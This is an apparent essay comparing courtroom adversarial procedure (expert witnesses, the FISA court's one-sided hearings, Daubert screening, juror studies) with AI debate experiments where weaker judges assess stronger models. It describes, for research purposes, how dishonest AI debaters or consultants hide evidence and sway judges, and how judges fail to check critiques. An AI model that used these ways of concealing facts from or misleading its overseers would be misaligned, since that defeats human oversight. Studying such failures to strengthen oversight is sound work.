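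The researchers assigned the experts to sides, so the gap can't come from lawyers hiring experts who already agree with them, although that also happens. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists and found that the more strongly they opposed the death penalty, the more willing they were to work for the defence in capital cases.

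Role-playing can also change what advocates believe. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2019) randomly assigned law students to one side of a classroom argument. Within 40 minutes, their predictions leaned towards their own side, and reminding them that prediction calls for neutrality did not help.

Contaminated testimony has no counterpart in an AI debate about a fixed text, because neither debater can change the words. But debaters could contaminate evidence they help produce, such as a third model's answers to their questions, the results of their own experiments, or scores on a scale that leaves room for interpretation. Developers would then have to consider who asks the questions, and whether the judge sees the whole exchange or only the answers.

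Experts' allegiance could matter even with a fixed text. Murrie's experts gave their professional opinions. If AI debaters lean towards their assigned side in the same way, the confidence ratings that Irving and colleagues proposed will be too high, even though there is no deliberate lie for an opponent to find. Studies of people can't show whether language models do this, but developers could check by assigning a model each side in turn and comparing its confidence.

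### People like having two lawyers

Thibaut and Walker's book also includes studies of perceived fairness, which Diamond and Zeisel describe. In one, the experimenters accused participants of business espionage in a simulated dispute and tried them under either the adversarial or the inquisitorial procedure. Both the accused and the onlookers preferred the adversarial trial. In another, students in the United States, England, France and Germany chose among four ways of presenting evidence. Students in all four countries preferred the adversarial one, although France and Germany don't use it.

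Diamond and Zeisel found this agreement impressive, but questioned whether students could represent the public. They also thought some experiments had tested a parody of continental procedure. European courts also have opposing lawyers, who make most of the suggestions about what evidence to present.

In a further study, the people on trial were more satisfied if there were two lawyers instead of one, if the lawyer was on their side, and if they had chosen the lawyer themselves. Only the number of lawyers affected onlookers' satisfaction. Someone who uses the result of an AI debate is much like an onlooker, and may trust the answer more just because two debaters contested it. Surveys of users' trust are therefore no substitute for checking whether the judge was right.

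Legal scholars often suspect that fairness and accuracy favour different procedures. In *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial*, a study of how online communities handle reports of harassment, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) summarise earlier research as finding that people often see adversarial models as fairer, while inquisitorial ones aim more directly at the truth. That aim does not guarantee accuracy, and the authors add that both fairness and accuracy depend heavily on local rules.

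### Who knows what to ask about

Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000) measured the accuracy of adversarial and inquisitorial procedure. One party deserved to win, and the other had a piece of information that would show it deserved to lose. The parties ran the inquiry in the adversarial version, while the referee ran it in the inquisitorial version, where the parties were only witnesses with an interest in the result.

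Which procedure worked better depended on what the party in the right knew about the information the other party was hiding. When they knew nothing about it, inquisitorial procedure revealed it more often and led to more accurate decisions. When they had a clue to it, adversarial procedure did better on both measures.

The likely reason is that an opponent can pursue hidden evidence only with some idea of what to look for. Suppose the seller of a used car has concealed a crash. A buyer who has found an old body shop invoice knows what to ask, and has more reason than any judge to keep asking. Without the invoice, the buyer may never raise the subject, so a passive judge would not hear about it.

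Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, used the rounds in which the decisive fact was never revealed to test Shin's theory that an adversarial judge can learn from a party's failure to prove its case. Their decision-makers did not reason that way. The adversarial ones were less accurate than the inquisitorial ones and more inclined to divide the disputed money equally. Sheth's receivers also inferred little from silence, so both experiments give reason to doubt that ordinary judges will draw the inferences that the disclosure models rely on.

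Equal division by the judge would cause problems in an AI debate. If the judge answers with a probability and gives 50% whenever the decisive fact is missing, a dishonest debater can turn a loss into a tie by hiding that fact. If developers base rewards on these probabilities, they will reward debaters for concealing information.

Block and colleagues' result predicts that AI debate will work well when both debaters have read the same documents, because each knows what the other is leaving out. This was true of Michael and colleagues' debates about stories, where judges did better with two advisers than with one. Debate should do worse when only one debater has the relevant information, such as the contents of files that only it has opened. In that case, a judge who can question the debaters or inspect the files may help more than an uninformed opponent. Giving each debater access to the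 other's internal computations, as Irving and colleagues proposed, would in effect give the uninformed debater the information it lacks.

This prediction rests on one stylised game, and only a handful of experiments have compared how well the two procedures find facts. The game also involved a gap in information, and a single fact settled the matter once someone revealed it. When the gap is in skill, an honest debater who can't find the flaw in an argument is like the buyer without the invoice, except that the judge is unlikely to find the flaw by taking over the questioning.

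## Debates over a hidden story, and hearings with one side absent

Block and colleagues hid one fact from the person deciding. Researchers who test AI debate have more often hidden a whole short story. The debaters have read the story, but the judge hasn't and must choose between two answers to a question about it.

Most of these questions come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes a question about what an alien ship is mainly concerned with. The right answer is delivering its human passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship's worry that its masters would be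 displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, and argued that bounty hunters typically make this demand. The other writer said that the story never mentions bounty hunters. Anyone who has read the story knows this is true, but a judge who has seen only a few quotations can't check it. The judge can still notice that none of the quotations mentions a bounty hunter.

### Early debates that did not help

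The same group had run a simpler test earlier that year, in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022). The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the full story. In one version of the task they had only the story, in another they also saw quotations that the writers had picked out, and in a third they saw both the quotations and the writers' arguments. The quotations made the workers more accurate, and they were most accurate when they saw the quotations without the arguments. A quarter of those who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments, which is reasonable because one writer in each pair was defending a wrong answer.

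The writers in that test never replied to each other, so the second experiment added a round of rebuttals. Sixteen judges, chosen for doing well in a trial run, had up to five minutes for each decision. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and the quotations, and 72.2% of the time when they also had the arguments and rebuttals. The difference was not statistically significant. Judges could also decline to answer. Parrish and colleagues changed the pay so that answering was worthwhile only if a judge was at least 75% sure, and the arguments still had no effect.

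These judges could look for the answer themselves, so they needed advocates less. A juror who had seen the car crash would probably pay less attention to the lawyers too.

### The New York University experiment

Michael and colleagues showed the judge only the passages of the story that the debaters chose to quote, which the system marked as genuine. Most people had answered the questions wrongly after 45 seconds with the story, but everyone with unlimited time had answered them correctly. Because the stories were fiction, the judges could rarely guess the answer from general knowledge. In 91% of debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

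The 19 participants worked both as debaters and as judges, and 12 of them were undergraduates from the university's debate team. Two debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. In each later round, the judge commented, asked questions and stated a new probability, and then the debaters replied in turn. Each debater had 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotation. The judge decided when to stop.

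Judges competed on a leaderboard. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round they requested. Before that deduction, a judge who gave the right answer 50% scored −1, one who gave it 80% scored about −0.3, and one who gave it 5% scored about −4.3. This formula rewards judges for stating their honest degree of belief, since a confident mistake lowers the score far more than a hedge. Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to that debater's answer. Debaters lost no points for extra rounds, because otherwise someone who expected to lose might have tried to lose quickly.

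In the consultancy sessions, the judge questioned a single adviser, who had twice the space. A random draw decided whether this adviser defended the right answer or the wrong one, and the judge knew that the chances were even. Michael and colleagues also ran both kinds of session with GPT-4, an AI model from OpenAI, in place of the human advocates:

| Who argued | Sessions | Judge was right | Average rounds |
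|---|---|---|---|
| Two human debaters | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| One human consultant | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| Two GPT-4 debaters | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| One GPT-4 consultant | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

If human debate and human consultancy were equally good, a gap as large as theirs would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would have scored only about 92.5%, because some of the official answers were doubtful. The judges in consultancies did worse than their 74% accuracy suggests. Their average score was −1.24, which is lower than they would have received for answering 50% at the start and ending the session. They lost points for long sessions and for sometimes being confidently wrong. The judges of human debates averaged −0.89.

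Debaters revealed only about 3.5% of the story on average and consultants 5.8%, so judges did better with debaters despite seeing less of the text. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more believable when an opponent who has read the story doesn't challenge it, while a consultant has to back up everything with quotations. If so, these judges drew the inference from silence that Sheth's receivers and Block and Parker's decision-makers mostly failed to draw. The inference was easier here because everyone knew that the opponent had the whole text and wanted to win.

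The experiment detected no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and about a third of the text it quoted in debates was repeated. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge in 40% of sessions. Adding an opponent helps little if judges can already tell when a consultant is lying.

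One weakness in the comparison is that Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't devise consultancy until June or add GPT-4 until July, and some of the participants changed in between. Their checks partly control for this. Even so, the advantage of ten percentage points comes from a few hundred sessions with 19 people, so it is encouraging but imprecise.

### Where the judges went wrong

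Michael and colleagues read every session in which people had argued and the judge had chosen the wrong answer, and labelled the causes, often more than one per session. In 13 of these consultancies (52%), the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. In 11 of the debates (46%), the honest debater had not presented important evidence when it was needed. The percentages are based on only about 25 sessions of each kind.

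Judges were often at fault in debates as well. In 38% of the debates they decided wrongly, judges had missed a clear argument by the honest debater. In a third, they had stopped too soon, either after a single round or right after switching answers, which left the debaters no chance to reply. Requiring one more round after any change of mind would fix part of this problem.

Michael and colleagues expected debate to become more reliable as AI systems improve, because a more skilful honest debater could miss less evidence. They expected consultancy to become less reliable, because a more skilful consultant would hide evidence better. They admitted that dishonest debaters would improve too.

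### Better debaters and worse consultants

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using AI debaters and the same kind of hidden story. To make a debater more persuasive, they had a model write up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a second model, standing in for the judge, rated highest. An AI judge chose the right answer more often as debaters became more persuasive, but less often as consultants did.

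With the strongest debaters, human judges were right 88% of the time in debates, compared with 78% in consultancies and 60% with no help. The figures for AI judges were 76%, 54% and 48%. The main causes of error were also the same as in New York. Judges erred in debates mostly because the honest side chose weak quotations, and in consultancies mostly because they never got the important quotations out of the dishonest adviser. These debaters were models of the GPT-4 generation, so Michael and colleagues probably failed to find an effect with GPT-4 because of how they used it.

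Khan and colleagues let some of their human judges question the debaters between rounds and gave others a finished transcript. Unexpectedly, the two groups were equally accurate. A judge's questions seem to matter less when an informed opponent is already asking them.

But the opponent's questions may not matter much either. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael separated the effect of hearing a second side from that of rebuttal. Their AI judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant. When it judged a consultant for each answer separately and the researchers averaged the two verdicts, it was right 72% of the time. Accuracy rose to 75% when the judge read both consultants' speeches together, although neither consultant had seen what the other wrote, and to 77% in a true debate. Most of the gain therefore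 came from having someone put the other case. The judge was also as accurate after one round of speeches, which left no room for rebuttal, as after two. The debaters were small models, and the researchers could not tell whether the debaters were bad at rebuttal or the judge was bad at using it.

Nobody appears to have repeated the New York University experiment with human debaters, but later studies with AI debaters and human judges also found that debate helped judges more than consultancy did. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy, whether they started with mainstream or sceptical views. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific and technical topics and deliberately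 included many people with false beliefs about them. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy after consultancy was about 50%. Neither study hid a text from the judge, so they support debate's general advantage over a lone adviser but don't replicate the hidden-story result.

### A court that hears only the government

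The closest legal counterpart to consultancy is a hearing with one side absent. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court routinely holds such hearings. Congress created it in 1978 to decide when the government may monitor suspected agents of foreign powers. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), a federal officer, with the Attorney General's approval, submits a sworn application that identifies or describes the target and gives the facts behind the suspicion. A judge considers the application *ex parte*, without hearing from the other side, and must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The target can't attend, because a suspected spy who knew about the hearing would try to avoid surveillance.

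In October 2016 the FBI asked a court for permission to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, as a suspected Russian agent. The court agreed, and renewed the permission three times in 2017. In December 2019 the Justice Department's Inspector General, who investigates misconduct and mistakes there, reported that the four applications contained at least 17 significant errors and omissions.

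The FBI had not told the court that Page was an approved contact of another US government agency from 2008 to 2013. Page had told that agency about meetings with Russian intelligence officers, including one that the FBI now presented as grounds for suspicion. The applications relied on a report that Page was a go-between for Russia and Paul Manafort, the campaign's chairman, but omitted Page's statement to an FBI informant that he had never met Manafort. In January 2017, the FBI interviewed the main source for that report and others like it. The source's account cast serious doubt on the reports, but the FBI did not tell the court this in its later applications. Before the last renewal, an FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page had not been a source for the other agency.

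Most of these failures resemble the failed consultancies in New York. The party with the file left out something important, and the judge did not know enough to ask for it. A consultant is supposed to conceal things and the FBI is not, but the analogy holds because an adviser convinced of a theory may omit the same facts as one who is lying. Government lawyers in a one-sided hearing have a special duty to report facts that hurt their case. The Inspector General found no evidence that the agents who prepared the applications had deliberately misled the court, but did not get a satisfactory explanation from them.

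An informed opponent could have corrected several of these omissions in minutes. Page knew about his contacts with the other agency and knew he had never met Manafort, but the court couldn't invite him.

### A stand-in for the missing side

Congress had already tried to supply a substitute. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 provided for outside lawyers to assist the surveillance court as *amici curiae*, or friends of the court. Under current law, the court must appoint one when it thinks an application presents "a novel or significant interpretation of the law," unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. It may appoint one in other cases. *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2021), a study of the first five years, called the record "mixed at best." The court had appointed nobody in several cases that seemed to raise obviously new or important legal questions.

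Even a court that appointed amici whenever the law required it could have missed the errors in the Page applications. They were errors of fact, and an ordinary application with a misleading account of the facts does not raise a new question of law. Because the application looks complete, the judge has no reason to think the case needs a second lawyer.

Congress came closer to addressing the problem in 2024 with the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. According to a list of the reforms from House Intelligence Committee Democrats, the court must appoint an attorney to review applications involving US persons, chiefly citizens and permanent residents. The attorney checks whether the evidence is strong enough, points out weaknesses, and recommends whether the judge should approve the application, deny it or ask for more information. Renewals must go back to the original judge if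 that judge is still on the court.

One part of the surveillance law, which let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual order for each target, lapsed on June 12, 2026. By mid-November Congress had not settled how to restore it, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The older part, which covers individual applications like those against Page, remains in force. Hearings on those applications are still one-sided, with a reviewing attorney for cases involving US persons and an amicus mainly for new questions of law.

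### An opponent who has not read the story

The hidden-story experiments support giving the judge an opponent who has read the same material as the adviser. They give much less support to the surveillance court's arrangement, because a lawyer who sees only the government's application is like a debater who has seen only the other side's quotations. Such a debater can still point out that a conclusion doesn't follow, that two statements conflict, or that nobody has quoted a bounty hunter. But they can't produce a passage the other side left out, and they may not know it exists.

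None of these experiments included a debater who had not read the story. The nearest evidence is Block and colleagues' experiment, in which opponents with no clue to the hidden fact exposed it less often than a referee did. This result suggests that the reviewing attorney will catch weak reasoning and unsupported claims more often than omissions. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy organisation, has proposed giving amici the material behind the applications, any evidence in the target's favour that the government has reported to the court, and the same access to court documents as the government. These changes would bring the amici closer to the debaters in New York, but the amici would still not have the FBI's own files, which contained the facts about Page.

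The Inspector General, a neutral investigator with access to the files, found those facts. The investigation team examined more than a million documents and conducted over 170 interviews. Inquisitorial procedure succeeded here, though slowly and only after the surveillance had ended. This also suggests that access to the file matters at least as much as a motive to attack it.

AI developers face the same choice when they ask a second model to criticise the first one's work. If the first model has searched thousands of company records and written a report, a critic that reads only the report is in the reviewing attorney's position, while one that can also search the records is in a New York debater's. The experimental support applies only to critics that can search the records.

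### An adviser who is wrong half the time

The size of debate's advantage is harder to carry over than its direction, because consultancy is a deliberately harsh comparison. Michael and colleagues had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time to imitate the worst case of training AI on human ratings, where raters can't tell true answers from false ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy look weaker than it is.

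Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, examined advisers that defend the answer they believe. They kept only the sessions in which the answer they had assigned matched the model's own choice. On questions about a hidden article, the model chose correctly 88% of the time, so a judge who accepted such an adviser's answer without listening would also be right 88% of the time. New York's judges, who followed whole debates, were right 84% of the time. In the 2024 study's version, the AI judges were more accurate overall with a lone adviser than with a debate.

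Debate did much better in the remaining cases, where the adviser had chosen the wrong answer. Judges tended to accept what a lone adviser told them, right or wrong. An opponent made them more likely to reject wrong answers, though they also rejected more right ones. Kenton and colleagues thought that catching the stronger model's mistakes was probably more important for training than accepting its right answers, since a judge who approves a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

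The FBI isn't assigned to seek surveillance of innocent people half the time, and nobody knows how often it does so by mistake. The Page case can't be used to estimate the rate, because the Inspector General examined it after a political controversy. In 2020, the same office checked 25 other applications against the FBI's supporting files and found apparent errors or unsupported statements in all of them, but the Justice Department later judged nearly all of these to be minor. If most applications are sound, an informed opponent would improve few outcomes and would sometimes persuade a judge to reject justified surveillance. Whether adding an opponent is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A developer can discard a good answer in training with little harm, but if a court rejects a sound application, the FBI may lose track of a real spy.

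## Disputes between experts when the judge lacks the skill to check

The judges in New York could have settled every dispute by reading the story. But a judge who lacks the skill to tell whether a computer program works, or whether a study shows that a chemical causes cancer, can't settle the question just by reading everything. Irving and colleagues designed debate for this problem, the skill gap. Courts have the same problem whenever two expert witnesses contradict each other in front of a jury.

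### Mixed results when nothing was hidden

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate between copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on questions in mathematics, logic and science where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy, but it did not consistently beat a judge answering alone. GPT-3.5, a weaker model than the debaters, did somewhat better after a debate, while another judge of similar strength showed no clear difference. The weakest judge and a judge that was the same model as the debaters both did better without the debate. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no difference.

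Results with newer AI judges are still mixed. When Carro and colleagues had AI models judge debates about little-known technologies, accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It fell from 85% to 79% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, though that drop may be due to chance.

### A critic who is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its version of debate, no model has to argue for an answer it rejects. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. Another copy, the critic, says whether the solution is right and why. A weaker model then labels the solution right or wrong. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends the same solution as a lone adviser, without a critic.

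The researchers used 976 competitive programming problems, where a program counts as right if it passes a set of hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 collection. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

They tried five pairs of models. In the names below, a number followed by B is the model's size in billions of parameters.

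| Debaters | Judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Wrong verdicts, lone adviser | Wrong verdicts, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 19.5% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | 19.2% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | 30.3% | 19.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 18.1% | 16.9% |
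| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | 23.6% | 22.4% |

Debate clearly helped the first three judges, which approved fewer wrong answers, but had no detectable effect on the last two. Gemini 3 Flash approved a wrong answer in 18.3% of its verdicts with a lone adviser and 8.3% after a debate, and it almost never rejected a right answer in either case.

About 74% of the larger Qwen model's programs were right, so a judge could reach about 74% accuracy by approving all of them. The researchers therefore relied on macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on right and wrong answers and averages the two scores. The score for wrong answers combines the share of them that the judge rejected with the share of the judge's rejections that were correct. On a scale of 0 to 100, debate raised macro-F1 by 14 points for the first two judges in the table and by almost 16 for the third. The changes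 for the last two were +1.4 and −0.2.

Such figures are reliable only if the answer key is correct. In an earlier experiment by the same team, on a different set of programming problems, judges approved 90% of the programs marked wrong after a debate and only 30% without one. The team traced this to faulty problems and tests. A later review found defects in 646 of the 1,140 problems, including a test that required three files in one folder to have the same name. Debaters had defended sensible programs that the tests marked wrong, and the judge had agreed with them.

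### The critic has to know better than the judge

In all five pairs, the debaters solved more problems than the judge and were better at checking solutions than at producing them. These advantages did not guarantee a useful critic. Only the critics in the three successful pairs could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could unaided.

The larger Qwen pair met this condition. Its judge scored 66 on macro-F1 when it saw only the problem and the program, and 85 when it also saw the critic's first message. The gpt-oss judge scored 79 without a critic and 77 with the critic's first message. Its critic was slightly worse than the judge alone, so the judge could not gain from its advice. A judge's skill at solving problems did not predict whether it would benefit. Gemini 3 Flash gained a great deal even though it could solve only one puzzle in eight.

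Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the researchers also ran a more direct test. They kept the larger Qwen pair's transcripts and replaced the judge with a copy of the debaters' model. The judge's score rose from 69 to 81 with a lone adviser, but only from 83 to 84 after debates. Debate's advantage shrank from 14 points to 3, as the explanation predicts, because the new judge could find more of the flaws itself.

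Part of debate's original 14-point advantage came from the judge's instructions, which were to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own test case before deciding. Without these instructions, the original judge scored 77 with a lone adviser, and debate's advantage fell to 7 points. The instructions had apparently encouraged the judge to invent flaws. In one debate, both debaters correctly said that a program worked, but the judge said the program would overwrite the last item in a list, even though the line above the one it quoted prevented this.

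### Checking a critique or taking its word

The judge also has to use the critique. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, their shorter account of the same experiments, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal contrast two programming problems.

The first problem asked for a program that builds a tree, a branching structure like a family tree. The user specifies the number of points and a target total. For each point, the program counts that point and everything below it, and the sum of these counts must equal the target. The program should refuse impossible requests, but the proposer's version refused only totals smaller than the number of points. With no critic, the judge worked through the problem's examples, tried one trivial case, ticked every box and approved the program.

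The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is higher than the proposer thought. With three points, the smallest total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, with one point at the top and two below it, but the program would accept a request for a total of 3. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, traced that request through the program, and changed its verdict. It only had to follow one small example, which it could do without knowing how to write the program.

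In the second problem, the critic correctly warned that the program would fail if the input was 0, where it printed 4 instead of 1. Running a few lines of code by hand would have shown this. Instead, the gpt-oss judge wrote in a table that the program had a special rule for 0, which it did not, and rejected the criticism with 99% confidence.

The researchers had Claude Opus review a sample of transcripts to estimate how common each kind of behaviour was. Claude counted a judge as checking if the judge did its own work, such as tracing the code or constructing a counterexample. Among correct verdicts, the three judges that benefited from debate checked at least 91% of the time after debates. The gpt-oss judge checked 82% of the time with a lone adviser but only 31% after a debate, and the smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%. These two judges tended to summarise the critic's disagreement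 as testimony. No human verified Claude's labels, but the fall from 82% to 31% is too large to dismiss easily.

The link between checking and accuracy is less certain. The judges that benefited scored within three points of the critic, about what they would have scored by copying its verdict every time. Copying was fairly safe here because the critics gave their own assessment and nobody had trained them to win. It would be much more dangerous with a critic that had learned to mislead. Both suggested conditions also failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show what happens when a judge ignores a critic that is more accurate than the judge.

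Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. For the judges that benefited, removing the later speeches left the verdict unchanged in 94–99% of cases. A second adviser could not replace the critic, because the judge needed someone to examine the answer it was judging. When two copies of the model separately solved a programming problem and each defended its own solution, the larger Qwen judge did no better than with one adviser, and the smallest judge did worse.

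A single critique takes less compute than a full debate and seems to be enough for labelling answers of this kind. Later speeches might matter more after training with debate, which these experiments didn't include. Before using debate on a new kind of task, Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers measure whether the critic beats the judge on a small set of problems with known answers, then read transcripts to see whether the judge checks what the critic says.

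### Why American judges screen experts

Under the US Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the trial judge must decide whether an expert's evidence is reliable and relevant enough before the jury can hear it. The judge may consider whether the theory can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed the research, how often the method gives wrong results, and whether the field accepts it. Many courts had previously asked only about general acceptance. Later decisions extended the screening to experts who are not scientists.

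The psychologist Margaret Kovera reviews three decades of research on this system in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. The Court expected some bad science to get past the judge, and named cross-examination, opposing evidence and instructions on the burden of proof as further safeguards. Cross-examination alone is weak protection because it works only if the lawyer finds the flaw and the jury understands it. An impressive expert may also sway jurors who can't follow the science, a worry that also motivated the older rule.

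Screening has a similar weakness, since most judges are not scientists either. Kovera and a colleague asked judges whether they would admit a psychologist's study in a sexual harassment case, giving some a sound version and others a flawed one. The study's quality did not affect their decisions. Lawyers did no better with the same materials. Whatever the study's quality, 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude it, and they rarely mentioned the flaws in the questions they planned for the expert.

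Screening the arguments in an AI debate could fail for the same reason. The Qwen and gpt-oss results suggest that screening would help only if the screening model could recognise bad arguments better than the judge can.

### Jurors who doubt both experts

In 2008, Kovera and Lora Levett tested the Supreme Court's assumption that an opposing expert is a safeguard. Mock jurors read a trial transcript in which a defence expert relied on either valid or flawed research. Some versions had no opposing expert. In the others, a prosecution expert also testified, and either addressed the defence expert's methods or did not.

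If jurors learn from a rebuttal, they should give less weight to flawed research and still believe sound research. Psychologists call this sensitivity. The alternative is scepticism, where jurors trust all experts less. An experiment with only flawed research could not distinguish sensitivity from scepticism, because jurors would give the research less weight in either case.

Levett and Kovera found that jurors who read any opposing expert testimony were more likely to convict, whether or not it addressed the methods and whether or not the defence's research was valid. According to Kovera's Association for Psychological Science review, the disagreement made jurors doubt that other scientists accepted the research, and they then doubted both experts. In a criminal trial, this scepticism can deprive a defendant of sound evidence.

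Other experiments are more encouraging, at least for some criticisms. In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) played 192 students a recorded trial in which a man blamed his colon cancer on chemicals at work. Each side's expert presented a study of rats. One study was sound, but the other had no control group, gave the rats unrealistic doses, and had not been peer reviewed. All the students heard lawyers attack both experts over their credentials, their fees and how often they testified. Half also heard a lawyer explain the flaws in the weak study.

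The students who heard about the flaws were more confident in the verdict that the sound study supported. At first they found the two experts about equally credible. After discussing the case in groups of six, they rated the expert with the sound study 5.1 out of 6 for credibility and the other expert 3.5. Students who had heard only the personal attacks rated them 4.8 and 4.4. Explaining the flaws had made the students more sensitive to the quality of the research without reducing their trust in the better expert.

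Whether cross-examination helps jurors probably depends on the kind of flaw in the evidence. In the experiments that Kovera reviews, it helped when a study lacked a control group, but not when a psychological test gave unreliable results or a study failed to measure what it claimed to measure. A missing control group is easy to understand once someone explains it, because without untreated rats nobody knows how many would have developed cancer anyway. The other flaws are harder for a layperson to recognise, even when a lawyer points them out.

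Good presentation can make a difficult criticism easier to follow. Kovera reports that an opposing expert improved jurors' judgments when a visual demonstration showed them each flaw and how it undermined the conclusion. Levett's *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* also cites research showing that people can learn to judge scientific quality better.

Without such help, jurors may fall back on signs of authority. *I Spy with My Little Eye* (McAuliff and Duckworth, 2010) found that when a study lacked a control group, mock jurors rated the defendant as more guilty if the study had been published. They seem to have relied on publication instead of checking the study, much as the gpt-oss judge treated the critic's objection as one more opinion.

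Competition between experts can help people who understand little make better decisions, though it may not close the gap between them and more skilled judges. *Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) found that competing experts told the truth often enough to improve jurors' decisions. But *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009), which reports a second set of experiments, found that competing testimony alone did not enable unsophisticated people to decide as well as sophisticated ones.

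### Criticism the listener can check

Developers can test AI judges for the jurors' problem by checking whether a critique changes the verdict on right answers, wrong answers or both. The critic's first message made the larger Qwen judge 35 percentage points less likely to approve a wrong program and about 2 points more likely to approve a right one. This is sensitivity, because a judge that had only become more suspicious would have approved fewer of both. The gpt-oss judge became 1 point more likely to approve right programs and 4.5 points more likely to approve wrong ones, so the critique did not help it tell them apart.

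Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, rejected too many correct puzzle solutions when it worked alone. The critic made it 33 percentage points more likely to approve a correct solution and 8.5 points more likely to approve a wrong one, so a critic's agreement can be as useful to a judge as its objections.

The AI critic could agree with the answer, so its disagreement was a sign that the answer might be wrong. Disagreement between opposing experts in court tells a juror much less, because a litigant will choose an expert who disagrees with the other side, and hired experts may lean towards the side that pays them. This difference, rather than skill, could explain much of the contrast between AI judges and jurors. An opponent's disagreement is just as uninformative in debates where each side is assigned its answer.

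With that reservation, both bodies of research support the conclusion that an adversary helps most when it raises a criticism the listener can check. A critic in an AI debate should give the judge a failing input or a calculation to repeat, and an expert witness should show jurors the missing comparison. Developers have an advantage here because they can let the judge run the program. If the gpt-oss judge could have entered 0 and seen the result, inventing a special rule would have been much harder.

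A better experiment could disprove this conclusion. Researchers could give all judges the same accurate verdicts from a critic and vary only the reasons, so that some judges see a counterexample they can trace and others see just "this is wrong." If both groups improved equally, checking would not explain the benefit. The researchers would have to decide beforehand which criticisms count as checkable, or they could protect the theory by calling a criticism checkable whenever people understood it.

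Some evidence points the other way. Participants in the study by Carro and colleagues read short arguments about unfamiliar subjects, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only funded early research. A layperson can't verify that from a 100-word speech, yet debate made the participants more accurate. They may have judged which side's account was more coherent. But even after the debates, they did not do much better than chance at choosing between the two statements.

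## Verified quotations and the rules of evidence

Participants in the study by Carro and colleagues had no way to check what a debater told them about aviation policy, but judges in the hidden-story experiments could at least trust the quotations. Irving and colleagues wanted debate to cover questions about material too large for a judge to read, such as a ten-gigapixel photograph of the sky, with the debaters revealing small parts of it. They wrote that this works only with a similar guarantee, that the revealed part "cannot be a lie." The economists' disclosure models make the same assumption. Courts can't take it for granted, so American courts rely on rules of evidence, some of which deal with problems that checking the wording of a quotation misses.

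### Checking the words

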